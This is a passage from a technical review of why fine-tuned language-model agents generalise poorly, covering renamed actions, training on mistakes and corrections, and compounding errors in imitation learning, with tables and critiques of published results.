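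Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with the right data can match RL, partly in reply to Chu and colleagues, who had found that RL handles changed rules better than SFT. Their Sokoban results support this conclusion only weakly, because the RL baseline was poor. Llama reached only 43% after RL, even with the usual names. RL in Sokoban also rewarded the model for matching the search algorithm's move, not for solving the puzzle, so it was close to imitation. In the card game, where the reward depended on the answer, RL beat the best SFT model on one of the hardest tests, which used five cards instead of four (37% against 23% for Llama).

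The experiment has other limits. It covers only two tasks and two models. For each method, the team reported the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions, excluding the fake condition. Their best recipe is supervised, but its reasoning examples come from a model trained with RL. Each Sokoban example is a single board and a single move, without the history of actions and observations that an agent trajectory contains.

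The amount that training changes the model seems to matter too. In an appendix, the team penalised Llama for moving its parameters away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, it solved between 48% and 67% of the renamed puzzles without ever seeing varied names, although its score with the usual names dropped to 77%. (They tried another penalty on the model's output probabilities, but two of the Qwen rows for it repeat the Llama rows digit for digit, so those results are best ignored.)

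Agents trained with RL also fail when their prompts change. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) reports that agents trained by reward on one version of a prompt succeeded with that version and failed with others. Tajdini and colleagues found a similar problem when they used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B to call software functions. Its accuracy on the original tools rose from 63.7% to 73.3%, but the gap between that score and its average on altered tools or requests widened slightly, from 29.8 points to 32.7. So the unchanging prompt causes at least part of the weakness, whichever way the model is trained.

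### Renaming commands in 16 environments

Sokoban has four moves and General Points takes a single answer. Gu and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to agents in ordinary benchmarks. Their method, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), renames the actions in six environments from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. One version uses synonyms, so that "search" becomes "find". The other uses meaningless symbols such as "z1" but keeps the description of what each action does.

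A small program sits between the agent and the environment. It puts the new names into everything the agent reads and translates the agent's commands back, so the environment itself does not change. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error.

The largest drops were in AgentBench's version of WebShop, among the AgentLM models that Zeng and colleagues trained from Llama 2. The score is out of 100 and measures how well the purchase fits the request.

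| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM, 7 billion parameters | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM, 13 billion | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM, 70 billion | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

WebShop has only two actions, "search" and "click". Replacing them with "query" and "select" removed nearly all of AgentLM's score at every size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The synonyms are a more convincing test than the symbols, because GPT-5-mini, which was not tuned on these trajectories, also collapsed with the symbols. The comparison models are commercial systems, not Llama 2 before this tuning, so the table does not show what the tuning changed in any one model.

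Tajdini and colleagues repeated the test on the smallest AgentLM, and its score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when "find" and "press" replaced the usual action names. They then trained the model to copy its own earlier behaviour under neutral names, with a penalty whenever its choice of action changed along with the names. After this training, which used no new demonstrations or rewards, it scored 76.0 with "find" and "press". The model could therefore already do the shopping task, and its low score was due to the changed names.

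However, the extra training did not help when the researchers swapped the two names, so that "search" clicked and "click" searched. The score was zero both before and after the training.

For the AgentGym environments, Gu and colleagues trained four models themselves and tested each one before and after, which is a better comparison. The models were Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. Averaged over the four, the scores changed like this:

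| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 16 → 87 | 12 → 73 | 13 → 80 |
| SciWorld | 50 → 84 | 46 → 61 | 43 → 54 |
| ALFWorld | 32 → 46 | 32 → 31 | 32 → 23 |

In WebShop, the trained agents kept most of their improvement under the new names. In SciWorld, they kept less than half of it but still beat the untrained agents. In ALFWorld, they lost all of it, and when the new names were symbols, they did worse than before training. The same kind of training can therefore teach agents mostly how to do the task in one environment and mostly specific wording in another.

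### Commands that no longer work

In one WebShop transcript, the trained agent writes "click[delft]", and the environment replies that "click" is invalid and that it should use "press" instead. The agent then writes "click[xx-large]", keeping the old verb and moving on to the next option as if the first click had worked. An ALFWorld agent does the same thing with "go to desk 1" and "go to drawer 1" after the environment tells it to use "navigate to".

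Gu and colleagues counted these outdated calls. In SciWorld with synonyms, training raised the average number per task from 0.15 to 13.2 for the smallest Gemma model and from 0.01 to 3.7 for Qwen3-8B. In WebShop after training, the smallest Gemma made 4.0 per task and Qwen3-8B made almost none, which is consistent with Qwen3-8B's higher score there (80, compared with 51 for Gemma).

A model can have a strong habit of this kind before it is trained on any expert trajectories. In SQLGym, a database task, the renamed "action" is the standard label that opens a block of SQL code. The untrained Gemma model used the old label 6.9 times per task when the new one was a synonym, presumably because it had seen the old label many times in ordinary text.

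Outdated calls do not explain the whole drop either. In ALFWorld, both Gemma models made fewer of them with symbols than with synonyms but scored lower. Some of the loss must come from trouble working out what the new commands do, a problem the same models did not have before training.

Changing what a familiar tool does can reduce a fine-tuned model's accuracy more than renaming the tool. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools. When they replaced the name of the adult ticket-price tool with a synonym, the model lost less than 5% of its accuracy. They then kept the original name but changed the tool's description so that it covered only service fees, and added a new tool for ticket prices. The fine-tuned model lost half its accuracy, while the model without fine-tuning,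 which was much less accurate to begin with, lost 30%.

A small change to a tool's name could also do more harm than a complete one. Adding "1" to the middle of the price tool's name reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 19%, perhaps because the new name was close enough to the old one to prompt the model to use the old one. Similar small changes to two other tools had almost no effect.

Varying the names helped here as well. When Lv and colleagues included training examples with reworded tool names and documentation, the performance loss from the changed description fell from 50% to 15%.

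But removing one shortcut can leave another. Tajdini and colleagues replaced all tool names with neutral labels during RL and added one near-duplicate tool to each list. When asked for the cheaper or faster of two equivalent tools, the resulting model chose and called the correct one 70.8% of the time if it came first in the list, but 16.5% of the time if the worse tool came first. The model had learned to use a tool's position instead of its name. Shuffling the lists and adding a slightly worse copy of every tool removed most of this bias. Adding a penalty for inconsistent choices then raised average accuracy on these requests from 51.7% to 53.6%, so most of the benefit came from the more varied training lists.

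### Measuring the preference for old names

A drop in score reflects both how strongly an agent prefers the old names and how well it recovers when they fail. To measure the preference alone, Gu and colleagues list both names in the prompt and let both work. In task $k$, let $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ and $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ be the number of times the agent uses each kind of name. The ratio of old to new measures the preference. Adding a small constant $\alpha$, usually 1, to both counts keeps the ratio defined when the agent never uses a new name.

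The ratios then have to be combined over $K$ tasks. Suppose an agent uses nine old names and no new ones in one task, and the reverse in another. With $\alpha = 1$ the ratios are 10 and 0.1. Their ordinary average is 5.05, which looks like a strong preference for old names, although the agent used both equally. Averaging the logarithms avoids this, because $\ln 10$ and $\ln 0.1$ cancel out. Converting back from logarithms gives the measure that the team calls Interface Reliance:

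$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+\alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+\alpha}\right).$$

For the two tasks above, IR is 1, meaning no preference. If a third task again has nine old names and no new ones, IR becomes $(10 \times 0.1 \times 10)^{1/3} \approx 2.2$. The team runs every test twice with the names in opposite orders, in case agents favour whichever name comes first.

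In SciWorld, training raised IR in all four models:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.88 | 7.69 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.22 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.79 | 3.94 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the highest value in the study is 15.5, for the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. There, the team renamed only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" and left the household commands unchanged. The value is therefore evidence that the model depends strongly on the output format, but not that it depends on commands like "go to".

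The WebShop result is harder to understand. The same AgentLM model has an IR of 1.00 there, and Gu and colleagues take values near 1 as a sign of weak preference between names. Yet the model's score falls from 61.2 to 4.44 when the old names stop working. IR is also exactly 1 if the test counts no calls, since $(0+\alpha)/(0+\alpha) = 1$, and this model's value stays at 1.00 whether $\alpha$ is 0.5, 1 or 2. Equal use of both names would give the same result, so the published figures cannot distinguish the two cases. The successful repair of the smaller AgentLM suggests that the name change did cause the collapse, so the IR value is doubtful.

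An appendix table of arithmetic means also conflicts with the main results. The arithmetic mean of positive ratios can't be lower than their geometric mean, but for the smallest Gemma model in SciWorld after training, the table gives 0.25 where IR, a geometric mean, is 7.69. The ratios in the appendix are probably inverted, which would explain the conflict. The counts of outdated calls support the direction shown in the main table.

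Gu and colleagues also tracked Qwen3-8B over eight passes through the AgentTuning data. In the database environment, early training raised the score with the original names and lowered it with new ones, while IR rose. Later, the scores with new names recovered and IR fell a little. The recovery was weaker in the operating-system environment. The team also trained Qwen3-8B and the smallest Gemma on trajectories from SciWorld, and there the gap between scores with original and new names lasted through all eight passes.

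Lv and colleagues describe robustness as getting worse with more training, but their price-tool figures partly contradict this. The loss from the changed description was 68% after 200 training steps and 50% after 800. The frozen-prompt hypothesis does not predict this recovery, because the list stays the same throughout training. Whatever the reason, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best ordinary score may choose one that is unusually sensitive to wording.

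### Results that wording does not explain

Some agents got worse even when the names stayed the same. Before training, Qwen3-14B solved every test task in Maze, a text navigation game, and Wordle, a word-guessing game. After training on AgentGym trajectories, which included both games, it solved only 8 of the 25 tasks in each (32%) with the original names, a drop too large to be chance. Qwen3-8B's scores fell almost as far. The instructions in these tests match the training data, so frozen instructions cannot be the cause of this drop. Training on short thoughts may have replaced the longer reasoning that Qwen3 models would otherwise write, but Gu and colleagues did not test this.

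Small score differences elsewhere in the study mean little. The Movie and Weather environments have 20 tasks each, so one task changes the score by five points. The ALFWorld scores in AgentBench are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 tasks there too, although the paper lists 50.

Agent-FLAN looks robust in several AgentBench environments mainly because its starting scores were so low that they could not fall much. It started at 0 in ALFWorld, 2.5 in the knowledge-graph environment and 6.25 in the operating-system one. Gu and colleagues say its stability fits its design, which was meant to separate format from reasoning, but caution that they have not shown a causal link. In WebShop, where it started at 46.1, its score collapsed as the others' did. Only the database environment gives real evidence of robustness, because its score there started at 28.3 and barely changed.

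### Many actions and little data

According to the team, environments differ because a model needs many examples of an action to learn what it does. If an environment has many actions and few trajectories, the model sees each action in only a few situations, and the exact string is easier to learn than its meaning. With few actions and plenty of data, the model can also learn the meaning.

This table compares the number of actions and training trajectories with the average change in score after renaming. The average covers both kinds of new name and all the trained agents, which are the four Qwen and Gemma models for AgentGym and the three AgentLM models for AgentBench.

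| Environment | Actions | Trajectories | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (AgentGym) | 26 | 2,120 | −26 |
| ALFWorld (AgentGym) | 13 | 2,420 | −19 |
| WebShop (AgentGym) | 2 | 3,930 | −10 |
| TextCraft (AgentGym) | 3 | 374 | −6 |
| SQLGym (AgentGym) | 1 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Weather (AgentGym) | 19 | 311 | −6 |
| Knowledge graph (AgentBench) | 7 | 324 | −7 |
| WebShop (AgentBench) | 2 | 351 | −53 |

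The first five rows roughly fit this explanation, but the last three do not. Weather has 19 actions and only 311 trajectories, so its drop should be among the largest, but the agents lost only six points. Its synonyms are mild, with "get" often becoming "fetch", but the agents did not collapse with symbols either. AgentBench's WebShop has about as much data as the knowledge-graph environment and fewer actions, yet its drop is far larger.

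The two versions of WebShop are the most useful comparison, because the task is the same and the version with eleven times as many trajectories had a much smaller drop. But the models also differ, since the AgentLM models come from Llama 2 and the AgentGym agents come from Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which are newer and may have followed instructions better even before the agent training.

All of this evidence is correlational. Gu and colleagues recommend collecting more trajectories or introducing the actions in stages, but they did not test their account by training one model on different amounts of data from the same environment.

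## Explanation two: the training data contain no mistakes to recover from

In one of Gu and colleagues' transcripts, an agent writes "click", gets an error message saying to write "press" instead, and writes "click" again. Unchanging instructions may explain the first "click", but they don't fully explain why the agent repeated it after the error message. Fu and colleagues offer another explanation: an agent trained only on correct steps has no example of an expert reading an error message and trying something else. They think this matters most in new environments, where an agent has to find the right actions by trial and error.

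The agent-tuning loss trains the model to predict each expert action from the history before it. If the expert never makes a mistake, no history contains a failed command, so the loss doesn't directly train what the model writes after one. As with the frozen prompts, this shows that training allows the agent to fail, but not that it causes the failure.

The premise that the training data contain no mistakes is also slightly too strong, because a record of a successful attempt can still contain one. Fu and colleagues list Agent-FLAN and AgentGym as having no correction steps, which probably means that nobody added any on purpose.

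The explanation is still in use. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate phone apps, and argues that records of successful runs do not teach an agent how to continue once it gets stuck.

### How AgentRefine generates mistakes and corrections

Fu and colleagues borrowed their method from tabletop role-playing games, where a game master describes a world and the players say what they do in it. GPT-4o wrote both parts. No program simulated the world, so the result of each action was GPT-4o's prediction.

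1. **Persona.** The team draws a short description of a person from a collection of a billion, so that the games vary.
2. **Script.** GPT-4o writes a game to suit that person, with places, objects, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has a name, a set of allowed parameters and a pattern that a valid command must match. The script also includes distracting places and objects, which make mistakes more likely.
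3. **Play.** In a single response, GPT-4o writes the turns of both sides. The player writes a thought and an action. The game master writes an observation and flags three kinds of error: a badly formed command, an action in the wrong place, and an action that achieves nothing or undoes an earlier one.
4. **Verification.** A program checks the format, the commands and whether the player finished the task. If the player writes an invalid command and the game master misses it, the program keeps the earlier turns and asks GPT-4o to continue from there. If the finished game has fewer than two error turns, GPT-4o writes it again from the start.

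The published pseudocode does not quite match the last rule. According to its comment, a game needs two error turns, but the code rejects only games with none, so some games in the dataset may have just one.

Most mistakes last a single turn before the player corrects them, and these turns make up about 16% of the data. The team then converted each game to the ReAct format, with the game master's observations as the environment's replies, and trained the main version of AgentRefine on 32,000 of these games.

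### The loss with wrong turns left out

Training on a mistake in the ordinary way would make the mistake more likely. Fu and colleagues therefore keep wrong turns in the history but remove them from the training targets. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the action at turn $t$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the notation used earlier, the loss for one trajectory is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\Big[\log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid u, c_{t-1}) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid u, c_{t-1}, h_t)\Big].$$

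(The published equation puts $m_t$ inside the logarithm, where a zero would make the value infinite. This must be a misprint.)

Suppose an agent at a countertop has to wash a tomato. The probabilities below are invented, and each covers the thought and the action together.

| Turn | Action | Observation | $m_t$ | Probability | Added to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take tomato 1 from countertop 1 | The agent has the tomato. | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
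| 2 | clean tomato 1 with sinkbasin 1 | Nothing happens. | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | go to sinkbasin 1 | The agent is at the sink. | 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 4 | clean tomato 1 with sinkbasin 1 | The tomato is clean. | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The loss is 1.94, and most of it comes from turn 3. Training will therefore mainly raise the probability of walking to the sink after a failed attempt to wash the tomato, which is the behaviour missing from error-free records. Including turn 2 would add 1.20 to the loss and also train the agent to try washing things before it reaches the sink. The commands at turns 2 and 4 are identical, so whether a command is a mistake depends on the situation.

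The error labels are therefore important, and the same model that wrote the games also wrote the labels. To check them, Fu and colleagues took one turn labelled right and one labelled wrong from each of 50 games. A human annotator agreed with 47 of the 50 "right" labels and 41 of the 50 "wrong" ones.

When a good turn is labelled "wrong", training loses a useful target, and the next turn "corrects" something that was fine. A mistake labelled "right" becomes a training target. If about 16% of turns are labelled "wrong", the human check implies that this happens to more than a quarter of the real mistakes, though that is a rough estimate based on only three turns.

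### What the corrections add in new environments

Fu and colleagues trained four versions on 8,000 trajectories each to find out which parts of the method matter. The table shows their progress rates in percent. The last column combines BabyAI, SciWorld, PDDL and Jericho, weighted by number of tasks as before.

| Version | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
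| Full method | 61.5 | 51.7 | 33.1 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 41 |
| Corrections present but not trained on | 58.8 | 45.6 | 22.7 | 37.4 | 16.1 | 34 |
| No mistakes or corrections in the data | 65.2 | 43.1 | 21.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 | 32 |
| Wrong turns trained on as well | 43.9 | 31.6 | 19.0 | 28.3 | 18.4 | 26 |

Without mistakes and corrections in the training data, progress fell by about 12 points in both SciWorld and Jericho. Chance variation between test runs is unlikely to explain drops that large, because the main AgentRefine model's progress in these two environments had a standard deviation of only 3.2 points across ten runs with random sampling.

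The version without mistakes needed a new dataset, so its games may differ from the full method's in other ways. The version that keeps the corrections but does not train on them avoids this problem because it uses the same games as the full method. Its performance fell nearly as much, which suggests that learning to write the corrections helps.

In ALFWorld, removing the corrections raised the progress rate from 61.5% to 65.2% and barely changed the success rate (48.5% with corrections, 49.3% without), although Fu and colleagues say that removing them caused a similar drop across all the tasks. ALFWorld is a new environment for all four versions, so corrections do not help in every new environment.

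The corrections also account for only part of AgentRefine's advantage over earlier agent-tuning. Agent-FLAN's weighted progress was 24, while AgentRefine reached 32 without any corrections and 41 with them. Roughly half of the improvement therefore had another cause, plausibly the variety of the generated games. Using GPT-4o to write the games seems to matter less, because training on 4,000 games written by the open model DeepSeek-V2.5 gave a weighted progress of 36, compared with 38 for the same number written by GPT-4o.

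Training on the wrong turns did the most harm. Fu and colleagues describe a drop of nearly 75% in SciWorld, but their table shows a smaller one, from 7.7% to 3.3% in success and from 33.1% to 19.0% in progress. The harm was still large in every environment, and they report that it got worse as training continued.

### Reworded commands again

Fu and colleagues conclude that learning to correct mistakes also makes agents robust. An appendix to their paper tests this by repeating the ALFWorld rewordings on smaller versions of AgentRefine. The success rates, in percent, were:

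| Training data | Original | "using" | "move to" | "from Y take X" | No space | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 trajectories | 48.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 40.2 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| 8,000, no mistakes or corrections | 49.3 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 52.9 | 38.8 | 48.8 |
| 4,000 trajectories | 36.6 | 41.8 | 37.3 | 26.1 | 13.4 | 31.0 |
| Without verification | 25.4 | 39.5 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 15.6 | 25.7 |

The agent that never saw a correction did just as well as the one that did. The agent with half as much data had plenty of corrections, but it lost nearly two thirds of its success when the space disappeared from object names. In this test, corrections were neither necessary for robustness nor enough to produce it. (The averages include the original game, but leaving it out changes them very little.)

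Fu and colleagues conclude from the table that the amount of data matters most for robustness. Under the frozen-prompt hypothesis, more games might help because each game has its own list of actions, so a model cannot predict the player's commands without reading the list. Much the same was true of Lin and colleagues' models when the names of the moves were random. Separating the two explanations would require an agent trained on many corrections in a single environment with fixed commands, which Fu and colleagues did not train.

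The test of reworded commands used ALFWorld, the one environment where corrections did not improve ordinary performance. Corrections might still protect an agent against rewording in other environments, such as SciWorld. But the published evidence supports a benefit on new tasks and does not show one for reworded commands.

### Training on whole failed attempts

AgentRefine needs examples of a mistake followed by a correction. Failed attempts are much easier to collect, because experts already produce them and dataset builders discard them. *Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they are worth keeping.

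The team had GPT-3.5 solve school mathematics problems with a calculator tool, and sorted the attempts by whether the final answer was right. To each problem they added a sentence asking for a solution that answers it correctly or incorrectly, depending on the attempt that followed. They trained Llama 2 chat models on both kinds, and at test time always asked for a correct solution. These are the average scores on four sets of mathematics problems, with about 10,000 failed attempts in the last two columns:

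| Model and number of successful attempts | Successes only | Failures added, unlabelled | Failures added, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7 billion, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13 billion, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13 billion, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

Adding failures to the training data helped most when successes were scarce. Adding 10,000 labelled failures helped the smaller model about as much as adding 3,000 successes. Most of that gain remained when the failures were unlabelled, although unlabelled failures hurt a 13-billion-parameter model trained with 5,000 successes. Two random strings worked as well as the labels "correct" and "incorrect", so the labels apparently just let the model distinguish successes from failures.

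Zeng and colleagues had found that unfiltered data made their agents worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the quantity and quality of the failures, and their results show that quality matters. With 2,000 successes in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 55.9 to 52.7 when the failures came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model instead of GPT-3.5. *ReflectRL* (2026) similarly reports that a model learned to reflect much better from failed attempts by expert models than from its own failures or those of a weaker model.

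However, these gains are not evidence that the agents learned to recover. In one of the failed attempts, the agent has to work out the pay for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and multiplies 50 by 60 by 12. The calculator returns 36,000 without an error message, and the agent gives that as its answer without trying again. Wang and colleagues also found that adding labelled failures raised the share of incorrect tool calls from 3.6% to 7.9%, even as accuracy on the main test set rose from 35.6% to 46.9%. They conclude that the models learned better reasoning from the failures but also picked up some of the bad actions.

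*NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, compares the method with direct preference optimisation and a standard form of RL. On mathematics, training with labelled failures gave an average score of 55.9, against 51.0 for successes alone and 51.1 for RL. The RL agent had little opportunity to explore, so the comparison applies when data and computing power are scarce.

Failed attempts can also be turned into training data by changing the goal. *AgentHER* (2026) looks for a different task that the failed attempt would have completed, uses two other models to check the match, and adds the task and the attempt to the training data as a success. This recovers useful data, but it gives the agent no practice in correcting mistakes, because the original mistake now counts as a correct action.

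### Mistakes and corrections in mathematics

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment on corrections, using computer-generated mathematics problems whose solutions calculate one quantity per step. At the start of some steps, they inserted a quantity that the model could not yet calculate, then a marker meaning "go back", then the correct step. They trained one model from scratch on these solutions and another on the same total amount of text from error-free solutions.

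On one set of the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free training data to 94% when the data contained mistakes at half of the steps. A model trained on data with mistakes at a fifth of the steps still went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average, so it had not learned to make mistakes on purpose.

The experiment also separates noticing a mistake from correcting it. Ye and colleagues trained a small detector on the internal state of the model that had seen only correct solutions. The detector identified with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, but it caught only about 60% of the model's own mistakes. Having the model retry whenever a detector found a mistake raised accuracy on the hardest problems by only about two points. If agents are similar, a clear error message may not be enough, because the agent still has to find something else to try.

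Ye and colleagues found that they did not need to leave the mistakes out of the loss. With mistakes at half of the steps, average accuracy was 97.5% when the loss included them and 97.7% when it didn't. Fu and colleagues note that they found the opposite.

This may be because the mistakes in the mathematics data are random, so no particular wrong step appears often, while the correct step still does. GPT-4o's mistakes in a game are more likely to be plausible ones that recur, such as acting before reaching the right place, and a model trained on them can learn to repeat them.

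Another difference is that Ye and colleagues trained from scratch, whereas Fu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. When Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on correct solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added parameters, the corrections brought no significant improvement. With the smallest LoRA setting, average accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.2% when the loss included the mistakes, but only to 90.5% when it didn't, so leaving them out mattered here too. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, but it required as much data as the original training.

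Ye and colleagues advise against teaching correction by fine-tuning. AgentRefine's results suggest that this advice is too broad for agents. A model such as Llama 3 was probably pretrained on many examples of people correcting mistakes, so fine-tuning may only need to bring out an ability the model already has.

### How often agents repeat a failed action

Better scores in new environments do not directly show that an agent recovers from mistakes more often, and Fu and colleagues did not count repeated errors. Their closest measurement of recovery uses Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a short reflection on a failed attempt before retrying the task. In ALFWorld, Reflexion raised AgentRefine's success rate from 44.8% to 90.3%, so AgentRefine completed about four fifths of the tasks it had first failed, compared with about half for Agent-FLAN. But Reflexion helped very little in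 the other four environments, where AgentRefine's score rose only from 14.4% to 16.6% in SciWorld and did not change in the other three.

Ordinary agent-tuning can reduce loops without special correction data. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) counts an agent as stuck if it repeats an action three times in a row. Before fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter model got stuck in 29.4% of tasks on one set of programming problems. Fine-tuning on 491 trajectories cut the rate by 4.6 to 18.6 percentage points across most of the models and test sets. This is evidence against the simple version of the explanation, but commands and tests fail so often in programming that even successful trajectories probably contain recoveries. Loops can also persist after fine-tuning. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), repeated searches and page visits were still a dominant cause of wrong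 answers after supervised fine-tuning.

*DeLoop* provides the clearest comparison of agents before and after recovery training. Chen and colleagues searched an agent's own attempts for loops and paired each repeated call with the first later action that broke the loop. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the later action more likely than the repeat. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, a much larger drop than SFT on solved trajectories produced.

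However, the agent's success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The agent also took fewer than 5 steps per task instead of 15, so in some tasks it may have stopped earlier rather than found a better approach. Larger models gained more. For the 32-billion-parameter version, loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Examples of recovery may not be the main reason the loops disappeared. When Chen and colleagues used RL with a penalty for each repeat and no examples of what to do instead, the loop rate still fell to 15.0%.

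Even with no training, what an agent can see of its history also affects whether it repeats a mistake. *MemArbiter* (2026) measures how often an agent repeats an action immediately after it fails. The rate ranged from 26.7% to 80.8%, depending on how the system chose what to keep in a small memory.

However, keeping a record of earlier actions can make an agent either less or more likely to repeat them. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repeated its latest completed call 3.3% of the time when the history included a record of that call, and 48.8% of the time when they removed the record. In Gumaan's much smaller models, a failed call in the history made a repeat more likely. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of that effect, but an instruction not to repeat the call did not help. The experiments differ both in model size and in whether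 the calls had completed or failed, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

More capable models often recover without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%). The paper also links recovery to completing the whole task, although this may be partly because both are more likely on easier tasks. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), agents simply retried the same action in only 12.1% of the runs where they responded to an obstacle. The looping seen in Agent-FLAN is therefore not typical of newer, stronger agents.

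AgentRefine is also limited because GPT-4o generated the mistakes in its training data, and the agent trained on them may make different ones. More corrections of the same kind would not fix this. He et al. instead collected corrections at the points where their own trained agent had stalled.

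## Explanation three: the agent trains only on situations the expert reached

An agent's mistakes can lead it into situations that no expert trajectory contains. Researchers use the term covariate shift for the difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts on its own.

If covariate shift causes the failures, the remedy is to train the agent in situations that its own actions produce, with an expert showing it what to do. In two studies of software agents, agents trained this way solved about four to six percentage points more tasks than agents trained with ordinary agent-tuning. But covariate shift cannot explain some failures, because they begin with the agent's first command, before it has made any mistake.

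### How mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of ordinary imitation can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the agent makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path. If it can never undo a mistake, it wastes every step from the first mistake onwards. By step $t$, it has made a mistake with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which is at most $\varepsilon t$. The expected number of wasted steps is therefore

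$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}t=\frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)}{2},$$

which is on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$. Now suppose that each mistake costs at most $u$ steps and the error rate stays at $\varepsilon$ throughout. The agent then makes about $\varepsilon T$ mistakes and wastes at most $u\varepsilon T$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $u = 3$, the figures are:

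| | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no mistake | 55% | 30% |
| Expected steps wasted if mistakes are permanent | 7.7 | 25.6 |
| Expected steps wasted if each mistake costs three steps | 1.8 | 3.6 |

An agent that chooses the right action 98% of the time has a 55% chance of finishing 30 steps without a mistake ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$). Doubling the task to 60 steps more than triples the expected number of wasted steps if the agent can't recover from a mistake, but only doubles it if the agent can.

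Recovery depends on the agent as well as the environment. Suppose that letting the agent take one more step before the expert takes over adds at most $u$ to the total cost, and that $\varepsilon$ is the agent's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the agent's extra cost over $T$ steps is then at most $u\varepsilon T$. The proof moves the handover to the expert later, one step at a time. Each move adds to the cost only if the agent disagrees with the expert at that step, and adding up these increases over $T$ steps gives the bound.

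Agent-tuning directly lowers the error rate only in situations that the expert reached. In ALFWorld, a rejected command changes nothing in the house, so an expert could recover in one turn. But an agent that never saw a rejected command in training may waste the rest of its turns after one. The rejected command also stays in the history that the model reads, so even if the agent returns to the same room, its input will never again match the expert's.

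### An objection from theory

These calculations keep the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that this makes imitation look worse than it is. They study the loss that agent-tuning uses and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

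Here $J$ is the average total reward, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the trained agent. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from, and $n$ is the number of expert trajectories. The length of the task does not appear. If a task only counts as a success or a failure, $R$ is 1.

The proof uses whole trajectories. Until they first disagree, the agent and the expert go through the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. Expert trajectories are therefore enough to estimate that chance. The agent earns the same reward as the expert unless they disagree, in which case it earns at most $R$ less.

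This is consistent with the earlier calculation. If the agent departs from the expert in a fraction $p$ of attempts, its error rate per step is about $p/T$, and multiplying by $T^2$ gives $pT$, which for a fixed $p$ grows linearly with $T$ rather than quadratically. Keeping $p$ fixed on longer tasks requires a lower error rate per step, and Foster and colleagues show that training on the same number of longer trajectories can achieve this. They also prove that, under the same assumptions, no interactive method can do better in general.

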